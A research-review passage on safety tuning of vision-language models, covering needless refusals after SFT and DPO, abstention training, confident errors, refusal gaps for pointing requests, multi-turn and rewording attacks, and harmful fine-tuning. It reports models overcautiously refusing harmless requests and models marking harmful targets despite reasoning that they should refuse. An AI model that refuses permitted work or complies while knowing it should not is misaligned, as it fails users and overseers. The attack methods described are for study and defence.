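After SFT, Qwen3-VL-8B and VisionReasoner-7B pointed at the right object as well as before and refused at most 5.3% of harmless requests like those in the training data. But refusals rose on MOSSBench, which the training data wasn't modelled on, from 15.3% to 24.7% for Qwen3-VL and from 2.3% to 13.0% for VisionReasoner. When the researchers removed the safety examples that called for a written answer and kept only those that called for pointing, Qwen3-VL refused 55.0% of MOSSBench.

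Balancing the training mix with harmless lookalikes therefore prevents most needless refusals of the kinds the lookalikes cover, but some needless refusals return on requests they don't cover. A developer whose users need letters read aloud should include harmless letters in the training data rather than rely on general examples to protect that use.

Current models still show a trade-off between safety and needless refusals. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones close to the boundary, with a rank correlation of 0.84. The Qwen3.5 family scored 98% to 99% on safety but answered only 78% to 84% of the harmless prompts. Questions about hate, discrimination and sensitive history drew the most needless refusals. Text inside an image can also cause needless refusals. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), nine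 of ten models refused fewer than 26% of harmless questions paired with a harmful picture, but refusal rates ranged from 10% to 60% when the picture contained text.

### Preference training in text-only models

The most direct evidence on DPO's own contribution comes from text-only models. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, took eight pretrained models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, taught each to follow instructions with SFT, then trained it on safety preference pairs. They compared DPO with IPO, with SafeDPO (which uses labels for whether each answer is safe) and with their own method, Suan. These are averages over the eight models, calculated from the individual results:

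| Training | HarmBench requests answered harmfully | Harmless OR-Bench requests refused | Helpfulness on AlpacaEval (1–5) | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.6% | 1.9% | 4.3 | 59.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 4.8% | 31.7% | 3.9 | 54.6% |
| SFT, then IPO | 26.3% | 4.0% | 4.3 | 58.3% |
| SFT, then SafeDPO | 5.1% | 20.6% | 3.2 | 49.9% |
| SFT, then Suan | 11.6% | 4.0% | 4.4 | 57.7% |

All the preference-trained models started from the same SFT models, so the extra refusals must come from the preference stage. DPO greatly reduced harmful answers but worsened the results in every other column of the table. MMLU tests school and professional knowledge, and there is no reason safety training should reduce it.

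Suan tries to avoid pushing hard on pairs the model already gets right. At the start of DPO, every pair has a weight of one half, even if the model already strongly favours the safe answer, because DPO measures only the change from the reference model. Suan's weight depends on the current probabilities:

$$\text{weight} = \sigma\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \tau\big)$$

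With τ at 1, the value Cherednichenko and Klypa chose, a pair has a weight of 0.05 if its safe answer leads by 2 in log-probability and 0.73 if it trails by 2. A second term penalises changes, up or down, in either answer's probability from its value under the reference model, which also limits likelihood displacement.

Suan gives a better balance than DPO, but it left more than twice as many harmful answers on HarmBench and still lost about 1 point on MMLU. The comparison also favours Suan, because Cherednichenko and Klypa chose its settings using three of the tests on which they then compared the methods, while they ran the other methods with their published defaults. The learning rate was 0.0002, ten times the highest rate among the multimodal studies compared earlier. DPO at a lower learning rate might have had much smaller side effects.

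The direction of the result is still credible, because Apertus 1.5 also refused far more harmless requests after text-only DPO. Anyone applying DPO to image safety pairs should expect more needless refusals until a test shows otherwise.

### When a model can see the answer and declines to give it

A fall in accuracy after safety tuning doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become worse at recognising what is in an image. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) asked three models ordinary questions about images, with and without an instruction to abstain if the answer was uncertain or not clearly visible. They changed only the instruction, so the study concerns cautious behaviour in general and doesn't measure the effects of training.

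With the instruction, Qwen3-VL-8B abstained on 56% of POPE's questions and 32% of VQAv2's; without it, the model abstained on none. LLaVA-1.6 abstained on 4% and 13% with the instruction. (The paper gives these rates as percentages a hundred times smaller, but one of them would then be less than one question out of 2,000, so they must be fractions.) Many of the questions had obvious answers, which the models gave correctly without the instruction.

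Gupta and Chakraborty tested whether the models had stopped using the image by corrupting it and measuring how much the score of the first word in the response changed. The image mattered throughout processing, even when the model abstained. But the first word of an abstention is part of the refusal, so the image could be influencing whether the model refuses without the answer being available inside the model. Their second experiment is more persuasive, because when they suppressed the internal activity associated with refusing, the models went back to giving answers based on the image.

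Developers should count abstentions separately from wrong answers on control benchmarks. An increase in wrong answers suggests damaged perception, which may need different image training, while an increase in abstentions suggests that the model abstains too readily, which better preference pairs might fix.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Some abstentions are useful, and preference pairs can teach a model when to abstain. Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, used clear photographs with questions that require specialist knowledge. They asked the model each question ten times and classed it as known if at least seven answers were right. For known questions, they used the correct answer as the chosen response and "I don't know" as the rejected one. For unknown questions, they chose "I don't know" and rejected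 the model's most confident wrong answer.

They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 20,000 examples and tested it on 3,000 more, of which 40% were unknown to the original model:

| Training | Correct answers | Proper abstentions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 1.8% | 47.6% |
| SFT | 34.4% | 32.7% | 67.1% |
| SFT, then DPO | 51.9% | 5.5% | 57.4% |
| ORPO | 45.9% | 14.1% | 60.0% |

SFT taught the model to abstain on most of the questions it couldn't answer, but the model also lost a quarter of its correct answers. DPO more than recovered that loss but undid most of the abstentions, possibly because 60% of the preference pairs penalised abstaining. ORPO, which combines imitation and preference in one loss, kept the correct answers and added some abstentions.

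The total counts a correct answer and a proper abstention equally, which suits few real uses. SFT's caution might be worth the lost answers for reading a medicine label, but probably not for identifying garden birds. DPO looks better when the prompt includes a few worked examples, where proper abstentions rose from 12.4% to 17.8% and correct answers fell by only 0.2 points. The paper's headline improvement, from 57.9% to 67.3%, also comes from that setting, but with CPO, which needs no reference model.

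### Confident errors from SFT to reinforcement learning

A wrong answer does more damage when the model seems sure of it, because software that sends doubtful answers to a person will let it through. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked text-only models 22,267 factual questions and counted an answer as confident if its average probability per token was at least 95%. Tülu 3, a text model based on Llama-3.1-8B, has a public checkpoint for each stage of training:

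| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Wrong share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 6.5% | 0.3% (63 answers) | 4% |
| SFT | 13.3% | 1.2% (258) | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% (621) | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.8% (852) | 13% |

Confident errors increased more than thirteenfold, with the most added during DPO. Confident correct answers also became much more common, so the chance that a confident answer is wrong rose less, roughly tripling. This chance is a fairer measure of the harm to someone who relies on the model's confidence.

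The DPO loss rewards a larger margin no matter how large the margin already is, which may explain part of the effect. In a separate experiment with Mistral-7B, the number of confident errors barely changed after one epoch of DPO (from 1,615 to 1,630), but rose to 1,890 after three epochs and 2,409 after eight. Accuracy fell from 47.6% after one epoch to 43.8% after eight. To address this, Huang and colleagues stop increasing a pair's margin beyond a cap, which is lower when the reference model was uncertain. With the cap, there were 1,559 confident errors after eight epochs and accuracy stayed at 47.6%.

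This was general training, not safety tuning, and none of the models accepted images as input. But several multimodal studies train with DPO for three epochs, so it would be worth checking whether their models become more confident in their remaining hallucinations.

### A deployment example

Whether a given rise in needless refusals is acceptable depends on how rare unsafe requests are. Suppose an app receives a million requests and 1 in 1,000 is unsafe. All the rates here are invented. Before tuning, the model answers half of the 1,000 unsafe requests, and afterwards it answers 5%, so tuning prevents 450 harmful answers. The cost depends on what happens to the other 999,000 requests:

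| Effect on harmless requests | Newly refused | For each harmful answer prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals rise by 10 points, but only among the 1% that sound risky | 999 | 2 |
| Refusals rise by 1 point everywhere | 9,990 | 22 |
| Refusals rise by 10 points everywhere | 99,900 | 222 |

In general, if *p* is the share of unsafe requests, Δ*h* the fall in the share of them that the model answers, and Δ*r* the rise in refusals of harmless ones, then

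$$\frac{\text{harmless requests newly refused}}{\text{harmful answers prevented}} = \frac{(1-p)\,\Delta r}{p\,\Delta h}$$

The first row is probably closest to the practical effect of a 10-point rise on XSTest, because XSTest consists entirely of questions that sound dangerous. Applying that rise to all traffic would overstate the number of needless refusals a hundredfold. But a small rise in refusals of ordinary requests, which XSTest can't measure, would matter far more than a large rise among risky-sounding ones.

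Whether tuning is worthwhile depends on which requests the model refuses and which harmful answers it withholds, not only on the ratio between them. Refusing 22 people a caption for a holiday photograph does little harm compared with giving out one set of workable bomb instructions, but refusing 22 blind people who ask about their medicine does more harm than a rude joke. Developers should weigh the categories separately, because the overall totals don't show these differences.

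In this example, the two counts are equal when refusals of harmless requests rise by only 0.045 percentage points. A test with 250 harmless questions can't detect a change that small. Even a developer who saw no new refusals would need to have tested about 6,700 representative requests to be reasonably confident that the true rise was below that level.

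## Whether the safety holds on new requests and after release

Most safety results so far come from tests with one image, one request and a text answer, and the requests are often worded much like the training examples. People also hold long conversations with a model, reword their questions and ask it to mark things in a picture. Once the weights are public, they can also train the model further. Refusals carry over to some of these situations much better than to others.

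### Requests to mark something in an image

Many multimodal models can answer with a point or a box on the image. Other software can then click on that spot or send a robot arm to it, possibly before anyone has seen the answer. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, from October 2026, tests whether models refuse harmful requests as reliably when they answer this way as when they answer in words. The researchers built 15,401 harmful requests and gave each one to the models once asking for words and once asking for a point or box. In one example, the photograph shows a divided neighbourhood and the user asks which group of people uses drugs. A model replied that nothing in the image supports such a claim when it was asked for words, but it returned a box when it was asked for one.

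The five models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Molmo2-8B, Qwen3-VL-8B and VisionReasoner-7B, an open model that writes out its reasoning. These are their average refusal rates:

| Kind of harm | Requests | Refused when asked for words | Refused when asked for a point or box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | 659 | 62.9% | 19.4% |
| Social stereotypes | 14,578 | 75.9% | 16.7% |
| Physical danger around robots | 164 | 43.8% | 12.7% |

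The average gap ranges from 31 to 59 percentage points, and every model refused less often in the second form for all three kinds of harm. Claude's refusal rate on direct harm fell only from 93.6% to 74.1%, while VisionReasoner's rate on stereotypes fell from 86.1% to 0.6%. The real gaps may be larger, because the scoring counted an empty answer or a box around something clearly irrelevant as a refusal, even if it was a failed attempt to comply.

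VisionReasoner's written reasoning suggests that the model often detects the problem and complies anyway. On the stereotype requests, its reasoning included an argument for refusing 64.5% of the time, yet its final answer marked a target more than 99% of the time. This mismatch persisted with safety instructions in the prompt, even when they included dummy coordinates as a way to refuse. Of the four models tested with such instructions, only Claude refused more than 40% of the pointing requests in any category.

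Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers used SFT to train Qwen3-VL-8B and VisionReasoner-7B on 120 to 300 refusals, mixed with harmless requests and ordinary pointing tasks. Refusals of harmful pointing requests rose by 77 to 95 points for direct harm and stereotypes, and by 64 to 85 points for dangers around robots, which the researchers had kept out of the training data. This transfer was uneven. One version of Qwen3-VL refused 97% of the held-out requests that would hurt a person, but only about 60% of those that would damage the robot or other property.

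Refusals carried over to a new subject, but not from words to pointing. When the safety examples asked only for words, Qwen3-VL refused fewer pointing requests than before any tuning. Its refusal rate on stereotypes fell from 15.0% to zero, even though it refused more questions about direct harm and robots. Safety examples that asked only for points and boxes improved refusals for both kinds of request.

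The comparison is slightly uneven because the words-only training had 20 refusals and the pointing-only training had 100. The researchers reply that 20 were enough to raise refusals of questions. But both runs also included ordinary pointing tasks, which always end with a location. In the words-only run, which had no pointing refusals, these tasks may have taught the model to mark whatever a user asks for. Either way, a developer whose model can point needs to train it on pointing refusals. In a DPO pair, the refusal would be the chosen answer and the box would be the rejected one. The study used only SFT, so it doesn't show how well such pairs would work.

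### Long conversations

Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMT*, collected 2,000 harmful requests with images and had AI models write four conversations around each one, with two, four, six and eight exchanges. They tested 17 models, all of which are now old. The table gives the share of harmful answers for five of them:

| Model | Single request | Two exchanges | Four exchanges | Eight exchanges |
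|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 35.8% | 46.8% | 50.8% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 10.7% | 19.1% | 30.2% | 42.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20.5% | 47.2% | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.8% | 32.9% | 39.2% | 48.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 41.4% | 42.4% | 54.1% | 54.2% |

All 17 models gave harmful answers more often after eight exchanges than to a single request, and more than half of each model's increase had happened by the fourth exchange. The rate of harmful answers ranged from 11% to 41% on single requests and from 42% to 57% by the eighth exchange. A low rate on single requests is therefore a poor guide to how a model behaves late in a conversation.

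The columns differ in more than length. The conversations also disguised harmful requests in known ways, and Zhu and colleagues rewrote exchanges in which the assistant refused. Each model therefore had to continue a conversation in which the assistant had already cooperated, even if that model would have refused the first message. Many of the requests also seem to be in the collection because models had refused them as single questions, which would make the starting rates look low.

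SafeMT counts an answer about money, health or law as harmful if it lacks a disclaimer, which probably helps explain why every model exceeded 65% on financial advice. The paper is good evidence that refusals weaken once a conversation has gone wrong, but its rates are probably too high for conversations where the model writes all its own replies.

VLGuard and SPA-VL consist of single requests, so neither trains a model to decline partway through a conversation. DPO could do this, because the input *x* in the loss can be a whole conversation instead of one question. The chosen answer would be a refusal to give the next step, and the rejected answer would contain that step. The training data should also include harmless conversations on similar subjects, or the model may learn to refuse requests just because a conversation is long.

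### The "safety mirage"

Chen and colleagues call the safety of tuned models a "safety mirage", because much of it depends on incidental wording. They had found that a VLGuard-tuned LLaVA refused harmless requests when the phrasing resembled that of harmful training examples. The same habit works in the other direction. They reworded VLGuard's harmful test requests so that the openings resembled those of harmless examples, while the meaning stayed the same. These are the shares that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered:

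| Training | Original wording | One rewording | Any of three rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety tuning | 64.3% | 74.4% | 90.3% |
| SFT with VLGuard mixed in | 0.2% | 24.7% | 55.0% |
| Unlearning with RMU | 1.3% | 5.1% | 10.2% |

RMU held up best, but mostly because it makes the model give irrelevant answers to harmful requests.

Two further checks suggest that the opening, rather than rewording in general, was responsible. Paraphrases without the new kind of opening had little effect, and masking the opening word made the tuned model much more likely to refuse. A standard attack test could easily miss this weakness, because the tuned model answered only 5.5% of requests when Chen and colleagues attached a machine-generated string to them instead.

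Preference training didn't prevent the problem. For the LLaVA trained with PPO on SPA-VL, the share of harmful requests answered rose from about 12% to nearly 30% after one rewording, and to over 60% when the researchers counted a request as answered if any of many attempts succeeded. The explanation may be different here. The opening that worked rarely appears in SPA-VL, so the model may have coped badly with unfamiliar wording. Chen and colleagues show examples of the same weakness in the DPO version but give no rate for it.

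"Mirage" is still too strong a word for the tuning as a whole. After one rewording, the tuned model answered a third as many harmful requests as the untuned one. The scoring also counted any relevant answer that wasn't a refusal as harmful, so a useful warning would have counted as harmful. VLGuard's narrow phrasing is a fault in one dataset, and more varied examples could reduce it.

The 0.2% figure does not hold up. A developer can get a more realistic estimate by having another model reword each harmful test request in several ways, then reporting the rate for a single rewording and for the worst of several. The worst-of-several rate is closer to what a persistent user would achieve.

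### When other people train the model further

The experiments above did not change the developer's weights. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (February 2026), Gulati and Raval fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a small Google model that accepts images, on 1,500 examples that pair photographs of faces with racially stereotyped answers. They tested whether this would also make the model less safe on other subjects.

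Gulati and Raval asked the model 250 ordinary questions about everyday photographs and 150 text-only questions on general subjects. The model answered each question three times. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for misalignment, meaning harmful or biased content, and they kept the worst of the three scores for each question.

The average score rose from 1.4 to 70.7 on the image questions and reached 41.2 on the text-only questions. A version of the training that adjusted fewer parameters left the text score at 1.2 but raised the image score to 39.1, so a text-only check would have found nothing wrong.

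In another run, only 10% of the training examples were harmful, and the image score was again 39.1. The paper reports the same score to two decimal places, and the same margin of error, for this run and the lighter training, so one of the two results may be a copying error. Neither is strong evidence until someone repeats the experiment.

The main result is large enough to take seriously, but it is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The study covers one small model, and its score measures how bad the answers to ordinary questions became, not how often the model helped with dangerous requests. Keeping the worst of three answers also raises the scores, although the averages show the same trends. The image scores may be higher partly because training always included a picture, and partly because everyday photographs often contain people, whom a model can stereotype.

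Gulati and Raval also report no run on harmless data alone, so their experiment doesn't test what an ordinary user's fine-tuning would do. LLaVA provides some evidence. Its training on images weakened the refusals it had inherited from Vicuna, and the few unsafe examples in the data explained only a small part of the change. Harmless training can therefore weaken refusals, though probably much less than training on deliberately harmful answers.

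These experiments do not show whether refusals learned through DPO last longer than those learned through SFT. Testing this would require tuning one model both ways, giving both versions the same later training and comparing them. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, use preference optimisation to make refusals in text-only models less fragile, but they explicitly exclude harmful fine-tuning from their study.

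### What developers and deployers can do

The available measures differ mainly in who has to carry them out. A deployer here is anyone who runs the model for users, whether or not they also train it.

| Measure | Who has to act | Does it work without the deployer's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Retest after every fine-tune | Whoever trained the model further | No |
| Mix safety examples into later training | Whoever trains the model further | No |
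| Add a separate guard model | Whoever runs the model | No |
| Leave dangerous material out of training | The original developer | Yes, unless someone trains the missing skill back in |

A deployer who fine-tunes a model for receipts or product photographs should rerun the safety tests on the result, even if none of the new data concerns safety. The tests need to include images, and also conversations or pointing if the product uses them. Developers can make this easier by publishing their test requests, settings and scores for comparison. If retesting reveals damage, the deployer still has to repair the model or go back to the earlier version.

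**Safety data in later training.** A deployer may not need a separate safety stage, since mixing VLGuard into LLaVA's ordinary training data worked about as well. Repairing a badly damaged model is harder. When Gulati and Raval retrained their damaged Gemma on about 2,000 safe examples from BeaverTails-V, its image score fell from 70.7 to 40.8, still far above the original 1.4. They chose examples from an unrelated subject because a deployer might not know what had caused the damage. Examples closer to the cause might do better. Restoring the original weights, where possible, is more reliable.

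The pointing study is another reason to choose the safety examples carefully. They should match the form of answer the product uses, and they need harmless lookalikes alongside them. When the researchers removed the lookalikes from their training mix, the model refused every harmless pointing request in the stereotype test.

A guard model is a separate classifier that checks the user's request, the answer or both. Fine-tuning the multimodal model doesn't alter the guard, which is its main advantage over refusals trained into that model. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, trained guards on 1.5 million examples. Their 8-billion-parameter guard averaged an F1 score of 79.7% at detecting unsafe content on seven multimodal tests, compared with 75.6% for the next best guard and 45.1% for Meta's Llama Guard 4.

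If a guard's precision and recall are both 80%, it misses a fifth of the unsafe material, and a fifth of its alarms are false. The share of false alarms would be much higher in ordinary use, where unsafe requests are far rarer. In the earlier example of a million requests with 1,000 unsafe ones, a guard that catches 80% of unsafe requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would catch 800 unsafe requests and flag 49,950 harmless ones. Blocking all of those would make a product very annoying, so a deployer might send flagged requests for a second check instead.

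Guards also differ in what they label unsafe. Wang and colleagues labelled their requests and answers with three existing guards, found that the labels often differed, and turned the patterns of agreement into a five-level scale. Their finished guard matched people's choice of level 59.8% of the time and came within one level 91.7% of the time. It also gives a risk score from 0 to 100, and a deployer can choose the cutoff. A service for blind people could set a lenient cutoff for personal letters, which is much easier than retraining the main model.

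A guard that reads only the latest request can miss danger that builds up over a conversation. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a moderator on whole conversations. It infers the user's intent and gives the main model the relevant safety rules, so it depends on the main model following them. Most of the models they tested became considerably safer with it, and it did better than LLaVAGuard, a guard trained on single questions and answers. Its training data came from SafeMT itself, so other conversations would be a harder test. It also caused some needless refusals, especially in the Llama models, and made little difference to the two LLaVA-NeXT models.

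A guard that checks requests before the main model answers might also help with pointing, since the harmful intent is the same whether the user wants text or a bounding box. Wang and colleagues didn't test this. A hosting company can at least require its customers to use a guard.

**Removing training data.** The last measure aims to make the model less capable of causing harm, so that safety depends less on refusals. Moonshot AI tried this with hacking-related data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Refusals might not be enough, as the earlier Kimi K3 had shown. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government institutes found that its safeguards didn't block offensive hacking tasks at all.

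InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) describes how Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training text and reinforcement-learning tasks. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material left in and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3.

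Moonshot trained one version with the material and one without it, which makes the comparison useful. Leaving it out doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. The released model is therefore still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Much of hacking probably depends on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The test doesn't show how much further training someone would need to restore the lost ability.

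Filtering is less promising for developers who build a multimodal model on someone else's language model. Chen and colleagues used a safety classifier to remove unsafe examples from both stages of LLaVA's image training. The resulting model answered 65.7% of VLGuard's harmful requests, compared with 64.3% for the original. LLaVA's language model, Vicuna, had already learned from its own training text, which the filter did not cover. Developers who train the language model themselves are best placed to leave out dangerous material, but even they can't remove a stereotype or a misuse of household bleach without also removing a good deal of ordinary knowledge.
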